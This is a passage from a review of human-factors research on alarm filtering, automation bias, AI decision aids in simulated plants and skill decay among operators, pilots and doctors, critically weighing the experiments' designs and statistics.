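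The team considered whether the scenarios had been too easy to reveal differences, but rejected the idea because the scores left room for improvement. The experiment's small size is harder to dismiss. With only six crews, and scenarios that varied a good deal in difficulty even within the simple and complex groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit from filtering.

A trial of alarm displays at a plant also found that how well a display worked could depend on operators' strategy for responding to alarms (*Plant Assesses Alarm Displays*, Chemical Processing).

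These changes of strategy suggest that a filter removes less practice than one would expect from the number of alarms it hides. Operators who diagnose faults from trends and process diagrams keep practising diagnosis whatever the alarm list contains. They may lose practice at comparing alarms, but they retain much of the knowledge needed to compare them.

This protection is likely to be weaker in an older control room. The simulator had overview screens and detailed diagrams that many plants lacked. The NRC team noted that operators in conventional rooms use the alarms to judge the overall state of the plant, and proposed repeating part of the experiment in a conventional room to see whether alarm design mattered more there.

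The same flexibility makes a loss of skill harder to detect. A crew that can no longer rank a long list of alarms may still score well in a well-equipped simulator by ignoring the list and going straight to the trends. A researcher who looked only at the final score would conclude that the crew's skill was intact. In a real plant, the crew might struggle if a fault developed too fast for them to search the diagrams, or if the relevant screen was unavailable.

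The NRC team suggested further trials in which operators had either no alarm system or only the alarm system. The alarm-only trial would suit research on skill, because the crew would have to rely on the alarm list. Researchers could also adapt the team's method of stopping the simulator to ask questions. They could ask each operator to rank the active alarms by importance and explain the first few choices, instead of asking about pressures and valves.

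### Late events, second faults and unusual alarms

The NRC report reviews earlier experiments, which had produced conflicting results. In 1982, Marshall tested a filter called HALO (Handling Alarms with Logic) on inexperienced students at Halden. The students looked at still pictures of alarm displays and named the fault. With filtered lists, they were more accurate for only some faults and were no faster.

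Baker and colleagues followed this in 1985 with a more realistic test. Seven two-operator crews worked through 12 simulated scenarios with three alarm systems, two of which had a filter. The filter removed about half the alarms, and operators could not get them back. Crews detected 81% of events early in a scenario but only 51% of late ones, when other alarms had already built up. The filter made little difference to the detection of late events, where it ought to help most. The systems also differed in how they displayed the alarms, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of filtering.

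Cutting the alarms by half may not have been enough. If 100 alarms arrive in ten minutes, a 50% cut leaves 50, which is still five times the consultancy exida's threshold for an alarm flood. In the last minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of 250 every ten minutes, so even a 75% cut would have left more than 60. A large percentage cut may still leave operators with a flood they can't sort, while removing some of the alarms that would have helped them make sense of it.

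Fujita got better results in the late 1980s with a Japanese system that used dynamic prioritisation. Its tiles lit red for faults that needed action, yellow for cautions and green for status information. Nine crews of three experienced operators used it in simulated accidents. They were no quicker to identify the first fault than crews with an ordinary alarm system, but they found a second fault faster in three of the four scenarios and took control action sooner in two.

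Fujita's study is the best evidence in the review that good ranking frees people's attention. Fujita concluded that the Japanese system reduced crews' fixation on the first fault, or cognitive lockup. The contrast with Baker's test could come from the different scenarios, the software's rules or how each alarm system fitted into its control room. It may also matter that Baker's filter deleted alarms, while the Japanese system used colour to mark the urgent ones, so Fujita's crews could still see information that the software had ranked low.

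In another study, Fujita and Sanquist asked three operators to think aloud during simulated malfunctions. The operators said they supported the alarm filter, but their performance did not improve with it. Researchers at Halden later found a similar mismatch between preference and performance. Three operators are too few for a firm conclusion, and Fujita and Sanquist found that thinking aloud revealed little about how the operators made decisions. Still, a plant that chooses a filter based on operators' preferences may get one that helps them much less than they think.

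In 1992, Fink and colleagues reported tests for the US Electric Power Research Institute in which 15 licensed operators used a simulator of the alarm system alone. In one version, the software suppressed the alarms that normally follow a shutdown of the reactor and turbine, so that unusual alarms stood out. Operators missed half as many of these "maverick" alarms as they did with a typical tile display. The suppressed version appeared on a computer screen, so the type of display may account for part of the gain.

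One of the operators objected to the suppression, saying that the timing of some normal shutdown alarms helps a crew understand how an upset is developing. The objection is compatible with the improved detection. Fink's team measured how quickly and accurately people could extract information from the alarm system, so their scores would show the gain in detection but not a slow loss of knowledge about what an ordinary shutdown looks like.

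### How many alarms people can handle

Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* describes an experiment in which the Center for Operator Performance, a research consortium, varied how fast alarms reached students. The students performed almost identically at the four lowest rates, from one to ten alarms in ten minutes, but significantly worse at 20. They did about 40% better when the display grouped alarms by priority.

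David Strobhar, a human factors engineer who has helped guide the Center's work, pointed out that this seems to contradict earlier EEMUA guidance, which described ten alarms in ten minutes as very likely to be unacceptable. The difference may be partly due to the setting, since working operators also deal with phone calls, maintenance requests and production targets.

If the result holds for professionals, it strengthens the case against heavily filtering alarms during calm shifts, since going from eight alarms in ten minutes to two would not measurably improve how well operators handle them. Fewer alarms might still make the job more pleasant, and a plant may have other good reasons to remove an alarm, such as it being false. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, there is room to improve how well operators handle them, and the grouped display offers a way to do so without hiding any alarms.

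However, the improvement from grouping came from a ranking that someone else had supplied. The students had to use the priority labels, not work them out, so they might have become good at going through the top group first without learning why an alarm belonged there.

The Center then tested refinery operators and pipeline controllers. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the researchers chose rates of 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms in ten minutes because the students had shown no effect at up to ten. They used the usual industry mix of high-, medium- and low-priority alarms.

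With that mix, an operator who received 30 alarms in ten minutes would see on average one or two high-priority alarms, four or five medium ones and 24 low ones. An operator who trusted the labels could deal with the top two groups at a manageable pace and leave the rest, while one without labels would have to judge all 30, or one every 20 seconds. An experiment in which every alarm has a sensible label is therefore a poor test of how well the same people could prioritise without one.

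### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

More recent experiments have tested software that offers a diagnosis and recommends a response. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, used a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with an average age of 25, and analysed the results of 87.

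The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first had unprioritised alarms and paper procedures. The second had prioritised alarms and paper procedures. The third, the on-screen group, had prioritised alarms and read the procedures on a screen. The fourth, the AI group, had the same setup as the on-screen group plus an AI adviser that detected faults early, warned of the likely consequences and gave a shortened list of steps that changed with the state of the plant.

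All participants faced the same three scenarios. In the easiest, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup was slow to start. In the hardest, a cooling failure threatened to overheat the reactor and set off an alarm flood. Participants could not repair the cooling system from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a colleague in the plant fixed it.

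Prioritising the alarms made little difference in the two easier scenarios. In the hardest, people with prioritised alarms failed significantly less often than those without, and kept the reactor under control for longer. They also silenced and acknowledged more alarms. These results agree with the student study by the Center for Operator Performance, where a display that grouped alarms by priority helped people cope with a high alarm rate.

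The AI adviser showed the opposite pattern, helping most in the two easier scenarios. There, the AI group reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster and had fewer alarms to deal with than the on-screen group. In the hardest scenario, the only significant difference was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

Amazu and colleagues also estimated each group's chance of success with a Bayesian network, which represents how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, and with a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of measurements into a probability.

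| Support | Middle scenario, Bayesian network | Middle scenario, logistic regression | Hardest scenario, Bayesian network | Hardest scenario, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprioritised alarms, paper procedures | 69% | 79% | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritised alarms, paper procedures | 87% | 84% | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures | 86% | 87% | 36% | 43% |
| Prioritised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI | 91% | 89% | 31% | 45% |

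The paper's conclusion emphasises the Bayesian network's result for the hardest scenario, where people with prioritised alarms and paper procedures did best, at 52%, compared with 31% for those with AI support. The researchers suggest that paper may have had the advantage of being simple and familiar. But the logistic regression puts the AI group first, at 45%, ahead of the paper group at 38%.

The models' results may differ because they handle the groups differently. The logistic regression has a single weight for the group number, which assumes that every added form of support changes the odds in the same direction, so it is badly suited to showing that one of the middle groups did best. The Bayesian network can treat each group separately, but it is then more affected by chance. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so a single participant could change its success rate by four or five percentage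 points.

The researchers compared each group only with the next, so they never compared the paper group directly with the AI group. In the hardest scenario, they found no significant difference in failures between paper and on-screen procedures, or between on-screen procedures with and without AI. The experiment doesn't establish that paper works better than AI, but it gives reason to doubt that an adviser that works well on simple faults will help as much in an alarm flood.

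Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested 47 people in the same simulator. All of them had on-screen procedures, and some also had AI advice. These groups appear to overlap with two of the four groups in the later paper, so the results don't independently support it. Abbas and colleagues report that the AI advice reduced perceived workload and improved awareness of the situation.

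They also compared participants' control settings with the AI's recommendations and found that larger departures from them were associated with worse outcomes, so following the advice tended to help in these scenarios. The analysis treated the AI's setting as the best one, so it couldn't distinguish participants who understood the plant from those who just copied the recommendation.

Abbas and colleagues also describe another team's experiment with 32 graduate students, whose backgrounds were similar to those of new nuclear operators. Software that helped the students choose the right procedure for an abnormal event reduced both their errors and their decision time by 25%. Students are a poor substitute for experienced operators in research on skill decay, because they don't yet have much skill to lose. They are closer to the recruits who might never learn to prioritise, and the useful test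 for them would be to take the software away after training and see what they had learned.

In the easiest formaldehyde scenario, the AI group opened fewer procedures than the on-screen group. That saved time, which may be what a plant wants from the tool, but for a trainee it also meant less contact with the full instructions. Trainees might learn less as a result, depending on how well the AI's short version covers the reasons for the instructions and what else their training includes.

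### Hours with a filter, not years

These experiments compared performance with and without a filter over hours or days. None took a filter away from people who had used it for a long time. In the NRC experiment, each crew had some filtering in 12 of its 16 trials, for a total of six to nine hours, which is less than one 12-hour shift. The three formaldehyde scenarios took less than an hour in total, and the Center for Operator Performance exposed its professional operators to the alarms for 60 minutes.

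The Halden crews switched between filtered and unfiltered alarms, so the researchers could in principle have checked whether a crew did worse with the full set of alarms straight after a run of filtered trials. That would be a short-term version of the effect this report examines. But the researchers varied the order of the trials from crew to crew so that any such effects would largely cancel out, which was the right choice for comparing alarm designs fairly.

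Each participant in the formaldehyde experiment used only one kind of support. A fourth scenario with the AI adviser switched off would have shown whether the AI group had begun to depend on it. A poor result after an hour would more likely reflect a change in habits or attention than the loss of an established skill, but the scenario would have been an easy first check.

The unfiltered trials at Halden are a useful starting point for a before-and-after test at a plant about to install a filter. Experienced operators at Halden scored about as well with every alarm on the mixed display as with a 75% reduction, so unfiltered scores that fell below filtered ones in later years would suggest a loss of skill. Researchers would also need to limit the crews' access to other screens in some trials, because good use of the trends on those screens could hide the decline.

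## Experiments on aids that fail to flag a problem

The filters in the simulator trials mostly worked as their designers intended. In other experiments, researchers gave people an aid that missed some problems or pointed to the wrong thing, then recorded what the people using it failed to notice. The results give some idea of what might happen when an alarm filter hides something important.

### Compliance and reliance

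*Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations* (Colcombe, 2006) uses cockpit collision warnings to explain two ways people can depend on an alarm aid. Compliance is how quickly and accurately someone responds when the aid gives a signal. Reliance is how free someone feels to do other work when it doesn't. An operator complies by ending a phone call to deal with the alarm at the top of the list, and relies on the aid by staying on the phone because no alarm has come up.

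Compliance (responding to an alarm) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) depend on different kinds of error. Frequent false alarms reduce compliance, which is the "cry wolf" effect. Frequent misses reduce reliance, because people start checking the instruments themselves, and their other work suffers somewhat. Designers of safety systems usually accept many false alarms so that the system misses very few real dangers. People who use such a system learn to doubt its alarms and to assume that nothing is wrong when it is silent.

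An alarm filter mostly tests reliance, because it mainly keeps alarms off the screen. Operators can often recognise a false alarm within minutes by checking the equipment, but they may never discover that an alarm was wrongly hidden, in which case the error won't make them more careful.

According to the research Colcombe reviews, people are most likely to overlook a fault the first time an aid misses one, though some of the effect remains on later misses. This makes the problem hard to measure, because each participant has only one first miss, and an experiment with 16 people gives only 16 observations of it. If the aid then misses several more faults within the hour, participants become warier than operators whose filter has given them no reason to doubt it in three years.

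### Low-ranked alarms that people ignored

*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator* (Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues, 2012) shows what can happen to alarms that software ranks low. In the experiment, 60 students had to keep water level, flow and temperature steady in a simple simulated plant. On a second screen, turned 45 degrees away, they also dealt with alarms for two faults, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube. They could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it to see the readings they needed for a diagnosis. Each fault had 40 alarm messages, and half the time the fault was real.

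For each fault, a student had either an ordinary alarm, which was false half the time, or a graded one. In the graded version, messages labelled "Alarm" were right 90% of the time and those labelled "Warning" 10% of the time. If all 40 messages carried one of these labels, the percentages imply 20 of each, with 18 real faults among the "Alarm" messages and two among the "Warning" messages. Someone who ignored every "Warning" would avoid 18 pointless checks but miss two of the 20 real faults.

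The students tended to ignore the "Warning" messages, but overall they did better with the graded alarms. Ragsdale and colleagues scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The students' average score for deciding which steam line alarms to acknowledge was 0.92 with graded alarms and 0.47 with ordinary ones. Graded alarms also helped them diagnose the ruptured tube (0.76 compared with 0.66), even though its readings could be misleading when the steam line had broken too.

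When the steam line had a graded alarm and the tube had an ordinary one, students tended not to check the steam line readings. They then had more trouble judging the tube alarm, because they didn't know whether the steam line had broken. An alarm that is probably false can still be worth checking if the answer affects how the operator should read another alarm. A filter that scores each alarm separately will not account for this.

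This aid never missed a fault completely, because its "OK" message was always right, so the experiment measured compliance with graded alarms but not reliance. It is still relevant to dynamic prioritisation, where a place at the bottom of the list works much like the "Warning" label. The students had two half-hour sessions in which to learn how seldom a "Warning" was real. Operators at a plant may not know how often their low-ranked alarms are real, and ignoring 10% of real faults would be much more harmful if one of them could damage the reactor.

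Grading alerts doesn't necessarily free people's attention for other work, either. In Colcombe's four cockpit experiments, people did worse at simultaneous tracking and memory tasks when the aid gave more false alarms, and graded alerts did not remove this effect.

### Highlighted targets and missed ones

Research on visual search is a closer parallel to a filter that draws attention to the wrong alarm. *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998) reports an experiment for the US Army in which eight soldiers and eight civilians searched pictures of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines. The pictures were shown on screens that surrounded them through 270 degrees. For half of the targets, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a marker when the target came into view.

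Some of the scenes also contained a nuclear device. The participants knew that reporting it took precedence over everything else, but they didn't expect to see it in any particular scene, and the arrow never pointed to it. The arrow helped them find the ordinary targets, but it also made them more likely to miss the nuclear device, because it drew their attention elsewhere. Across the experiment, they were better at detecting targets they expected, whatever the targets' priority.

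The arrow correctly led people to real targets. An alarm filter could do similar harm while following its rules correctly. If it puts a familiar pump failure at the top of the list, the crew may overlook an unfamiliar alarm further down that no rule covers. The nuclear device was visible to anyone who looked in the right direction, so missing it was more like missing an alarm on a ranked list than missing one that a filter had deleted.

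Participants missed the unexpected device less often when the display's markings, including the arrow, stayed aligned with the terrain than when they stayed in a fixed place on the display. Control-room designers might get a similar benefit from marking important alarms on a diagram of the plant, where operators can see the surrounding equipment, but the experiment can't establish that.

Yeh and Wickens (2000) followed this up in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, varying the reliability of cues as 16 military personnel looked for camouflaged targets. Yeh's dissertation from the same year, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, again found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that how strongly they did so depended on their reliability.

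Newer experiments give weaker evidence that a correct cue makes people miss something more important. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments, using a wide desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. People searched for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected, higher-priority target that was never cued. Cues made the searches more efficient in all three experiments, and people tended to follow them even when they pointed to the wrong object. But Warden found only a trend towards missing the high-priority target.

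Warden uses a simple model of search that helps explain why people don't look further. If a list has N items and each takes time t to inspect, finding a particular one takes about a + tN/2 on average, where a is the time needed to respond. With a perfect cue, it takes a + t. Confirming that an item is absent takes a + tN, because the person must inspect the whole list.

Suppose a list has 30 alarms and an operator takes two seconds to read each. Ignoring response time, the operator finds a particular alarm in about 30 seconds without help and in two seconds with a perfect cue. But confirming that no other alarm is more important than the highlighted one means reading all 30, which takes a minute. An operator who checks the software's choice properly therefore saves no time. The filter saves time mostly because operators don't look at the other alarms, so training them to check more often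 would use up much of the time saved.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a more general pattern in which more automation improves performance while the software works but worsens it when the software fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, or how much of a task the software does. The degree is low if a program only gathers information, and high if it also analyses the information, chooses an action and carries it out.

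In 2014, the same group published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means that performance always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relationship.

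| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the software worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after a complete breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

These figures show the direction of the effects but not their size, because the researchers ranked one version above another whenever the difference was statistically significant. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

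The second and third rows of the table correspond to different problems with an alarm filter. A complete breakdown is like the filter going offline, which leaves the operator to sort every alarm. A filter that hides one important alarm without warning belongs under awareness, because the researchers counted failure to notice the software's mistakes as evidence of poor awareness.

The researchers also looked separately at six experiments where some versions only supplied information and others recommended or chose an action. Only two of these measured performance after a breakdown, both with students, and the average score was −0.90. The researchers concluded that software does most harm once it takes over the choice of action. This would suggest that simple alarm filters do less harm, since they leave that choice to the operator. However, the cueing studies found that directing people's attention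 can do harm even when they still choose what to do.

An AI system that recommends a response to an alarm flood, like the adviser in the formaldehyde simulator, is on the riskier side of this distinction. A ranked list is harder to classify. In principle it only supplies information, but if an operator always starts at the top, the ranking in effect determines what they do next.

### A different result in nuclear simulators

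Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Two of those four recruited military personnel for tasks that did not fully match their expertise, and the other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little evidence of the expected drawbacks in these four experiments, and argued that results from simple laboratory tasks don't carry over to complex workplaces.

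The criticism of the meta-analysis is fair, but the four experiments can't support the opposite conclusion. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how people performed after the automation failed, and it found no effect in either direction.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) provides better evidence, from a full-mission nuclear simulator. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how crews handled a failure, and their awareness of the situation improved.

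Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe two other studies that point the same way. In the French electricity company EDF's simulator, participants worked more efficiently with automated procedures in routine conditions and did no worse in a failure. However, they were mostly engineers, worked alone and didn't have to use the system. In a study at Halden in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, recordings and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of events. They found 17 probable cases and had experts examine them, but concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

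Wickens and colleagues replied that the 2020 experiment had not tested their claim. In the experiment, a valve failed to close, but the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps crews manage faults should help when a valve sticks, and more help might well be better. To test the lumberjack effect, the researchers would have had to withdraw the aid or make it give wrong instructions. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and with eight crews it could have missed a real difference.

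The operators' own ratings did show more signs of being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, as expected. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' measured performance was no worse, but Wickens and colleagues thought they deserved more weight. Earlier trials of alarm filters give reason for caution about such ratings, because operators' opinions of a filter were often a poor guide to their performance with it.

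The two groups also disagreed about how to measure awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various plant measurements were in the current situation. Wickens and colleagues objected that this partly tests general knowledge of the plant, and that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. That is a reasonable objection to calling the result "awareness", but judging which measurements matter at the time is close to prioritisation, and operators' scores improved with more automation. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that automation harms the ability to prioritise, at least over the length of an experiment.

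Tao's (2021) results are consistent with the lumberjack effect, unlike those of some other nuclear studies. In tests of emergency procedures for a nuclear plant, a high degree of automation improved performance and lowered mental workload but reduced operators' awareness of the situation.

The two sides most likely disagree because they studied different kinds of failure. Professional crews with a working aid coped well with a fault in the plant, while students did worse when the aid itself broke down, and both findings could be true. The crews also had many other ways to find out what was happening. The Halden crews, for example, switched from the alarm list to the process diagrams. The NRC notes that real operators can take many paths to a successful outcome, which makes controlled experiments with them difficult. Having so many paths also makes it easy to miss a harmful effect on one of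 them.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), a later paper by the same two researchers, uses three aviation incidents to argue that narrow definitions of automation failure leave out events that matter. Alarm filters show why failure is hard to define. A rule may correctly hide low-pressure alarms during shutdowns, until a pipe leaks during one. The program is then working as its designers wrote it, but the operators are missing the alarm they need. For them, this is much closer to a broken aid than to a stuck valve, so the 2020 result offers little reassurance about filters that hide the wrong alarm.

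### Wrong advice from AI

Recent research on AI aids consists mainly of experiments on advice, most of them in medicine. Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) reviews this work for specialists who use AI to help assess nuclear plant safety. Stein divides automation bias into errors of omission, which come from misplaced reliance, and errors of commission, which come from misplaced compliance.

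Good AI advice made clinicians more accurate in two experiments. In a trial published in 2025, help from the language model GPT-4 raised the accuracy of doctors' decisions about patients with chest pain from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another. In a larger American experiment with written cases, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points.

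In the American experiment, systematically biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding explanations made little difference, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below where it had started. This gives less reason to expect that explaining a filter's ranking will help operators catch its mistakes, although alarm-system designers might find a better form of explanation.

Stein stresses that the harm from biased advice was much larger than the benefit from accurate advice. How often the advice is wrong matters just as much. If the effects averaged out over many cases, the aid would do net harm only if its advice were biased in at least 20% to 28% of them. A filter that errs in one case in 100 could therefore improve results overall and still contribute to a rare disaster, which is more serious in a power station than in a set of written cases.

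Having several people in the room may not help much. In an experiment that Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but having to follow a procedure didn't have the same effect. Experts were less prone to automation bias than novices, though not immune.

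Stein also warns that reviewers will gradually lose their skills if AI takes over their routine checks. This is plausible, but the experiments the review draws on only measured what people did with an aid over a short period. Stein acknowledges that direct evidence from nuclear review is limited because few regulators use AI this way on a large scale.

### Missing a problem without losing the skill

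Some of these experiments show directly that people can make such mistakes while their skill is intact. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they would not.

The medical results are similar. In several studies, clinicians switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases after seeing the computer's advice. They could evidently do the task unaided. In another experiment, trainee doctors read 57% of heart traces correctly on their own but only 48% when researchers deliberately gave them a wrong computer interpretation. This nine-point fall happened within one session, too quickly for the trainees to have lost the skill, so it reflects the influence of the advice.

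Misses caused by reliance have a similar explanation. The people in the experiment could recognise the nuclear device but missed it because they were looking where the arrow pointed. An operator who overlooks a low-ranked alarm may likewise still have the skill to rank it correctly.

Performance after the aid breaks down completely is more informative, because people know they must do the task themselves. But a poor result can still have causes other than lost skill. Someone who has let the software run the process for an hour may not know its current state, and will need time to catch up however skilled they are. In experiments with students, those with the most automation may also have had the least practice at doing the task by hand. They would then do worse because they had learned less during the session, which is a small-scale version of non-acquisition.

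To separate dependence from a lack of skill, researchers could pause the simulator, as in the Halden trials, after a crew has overlooked an alarm that the filter ranked low. They could then ask the crew which alarm on the full, unranked list to deal with first. They should also pause at uneventful moments, so that a pause doesn't give the problem away. If the crew picks the right alarm, it had the skill but wasn't using it; otherwise, it may have lost the skill or never had it.

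## Studies of skill after practice stops

The experiments with faulty aids lasted hours, too short a time for a skill to fade. Other researchers have tested people weeks or months after they stopped practising a task, or after software took over part of it. None of the participants ranked alarms, but the results give some idea of how quickly that ability might decline.

### How fast unused skills fade

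*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from earlier research. In the typical study, people learned a skill, took a test and took it again after a period without practice. The researchers expressed each change as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A d of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 in either direction is a large effect.

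| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after more than a year without practice would do worse than about 90% of people fresh from training. The paper also says these people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, but that misreads the statistic. An effect size compares a change with the spread of scores between people and can't show what percentage of a skill remains.

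The table also can't be read as a forgetting curve. The average loss is larger after 8 to 14 days than after a year, probably because different studies, with different tasks, supplied the figures for each period. Half the results concern gaps of a week or less, and 88% come from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis of 111 effects from research relevant to workplaces, found an average loss of 0.38, compared with 0.95 across all of Arthur and colleagues' results. It found no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap. A plant manager can't use either average to predict how soon operators would need practice.

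Arthur and colleagues also found a larger average loss for cognitive tasks, such as problem solving and decision making, than for physical ones (1.15 versus 0.75). Ranking alarms is almost entirely cognitive, so skill at it probably fades faster than physical skills do. Accuracy declined more than speed, with average losses of 1.00 and 0.32. Operators who are out of practice might therefore respond to an alarm flood almost as promptly as before but choose the wrong alarm.

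People lost much more skill when the second test took place in different conditions from the first (2.07 compared with 0.94), although only four results involved a change of conditions. When a filter fails, operators face a long, unranked list unlike their usual screen, so some of their difficulty could come from the unfamiliar display.

These averages could easily overstate the effect of a filter. Participants had usually just learned the skill and then stopped using it completely, whereas experienced operators still rank the alarms that the filter lets through. Operators come closest to complete disuse with types of alarm that a strict filter always deletes.

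### Airline pilots without their automation

Airline pilots are a better comparison, because they keep working while software does much of the task. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots had flown about 17,800 hours on average, with 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and sets up each leg of the route in turn.

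An older experiment found that pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of the thinking skill that instrument flying requires. Casner and colleagues found a similar difference between the two kinds of skill in pilots who had never stopped flying. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with the autopilot off and without the flight director, which shows pilots how to move the controls. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival without either aid, they kept to 47 of 48 assigned courses and 43 of 48 assigned altitudes.

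None of the pilots practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, and they did worse at it. Fifteen could tune the equipment and 15 could fly to the beacon, so they remembered how it worked. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant navigation error. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what should happen next. Control-room operators need a similar ability to notice that an expected alarm hasn't come.

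In another part of the test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns pilots of instrument failures, then made some instruments give false readings. The pilots almost always remarked that something was wrong, but with a faulty altimeter, only 11 of the 16 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off, and half the group set it off at least four times. A control-room test that scored only whether operators noticed a problem could similarly miss a decline in their ability to interpret it.

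The study has no scores from before the pilots began using automation, so it can't show whether they had become worse at diagnosing unusual faults or whether some had never been good at it. Pilots who said they had practised such diagnosis in training did no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing. If so, operators who regularly look through the suppressed alarms might keep their skill at prioritising, even if colleagues using the same filter lose theirs. But the study had only 16 pilots and one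 day of testing, and distractible people may simply fly worse.

*Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018), a thesis from Iowa State University, looked more directly at whether using an aid counts as practice. Volz interviewed pilots about the skills involved in planning a flight, then compared groups that relied on automation to different degrees over five trials. After nine weeks, calculation and estimation skills had declined, and using the aid was not enough to maintain them. People who returned to the manual method after a break took longer and found the work more demanding.

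Volz's results suggest that plants may be wrong to count time spent with a filter as practice in handling alarms. An operator who reads a ranked list needn't compare the alarms, just as someone who reads a finished fuel calculation doesn't do the arithmetic. The parallel is imperfect, because calculation has fixed steps while ranking alarms depends on knowing the plant. The results also suggest that a loss of skill can appear as slowness and effort, which an operator could hide on a quiet shift but not when many alarms arrive at once.

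### Doctors who used AI to find growths

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

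The researchers looked back at 1,443 examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI system was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

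Because this was an observational study, something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres then took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Regression to the mean could also have contributed, since an unusually high rate tends to fall back by chance. The centre with the highest starting rate (39.7%) had the largest fall (12.1 percentage points).

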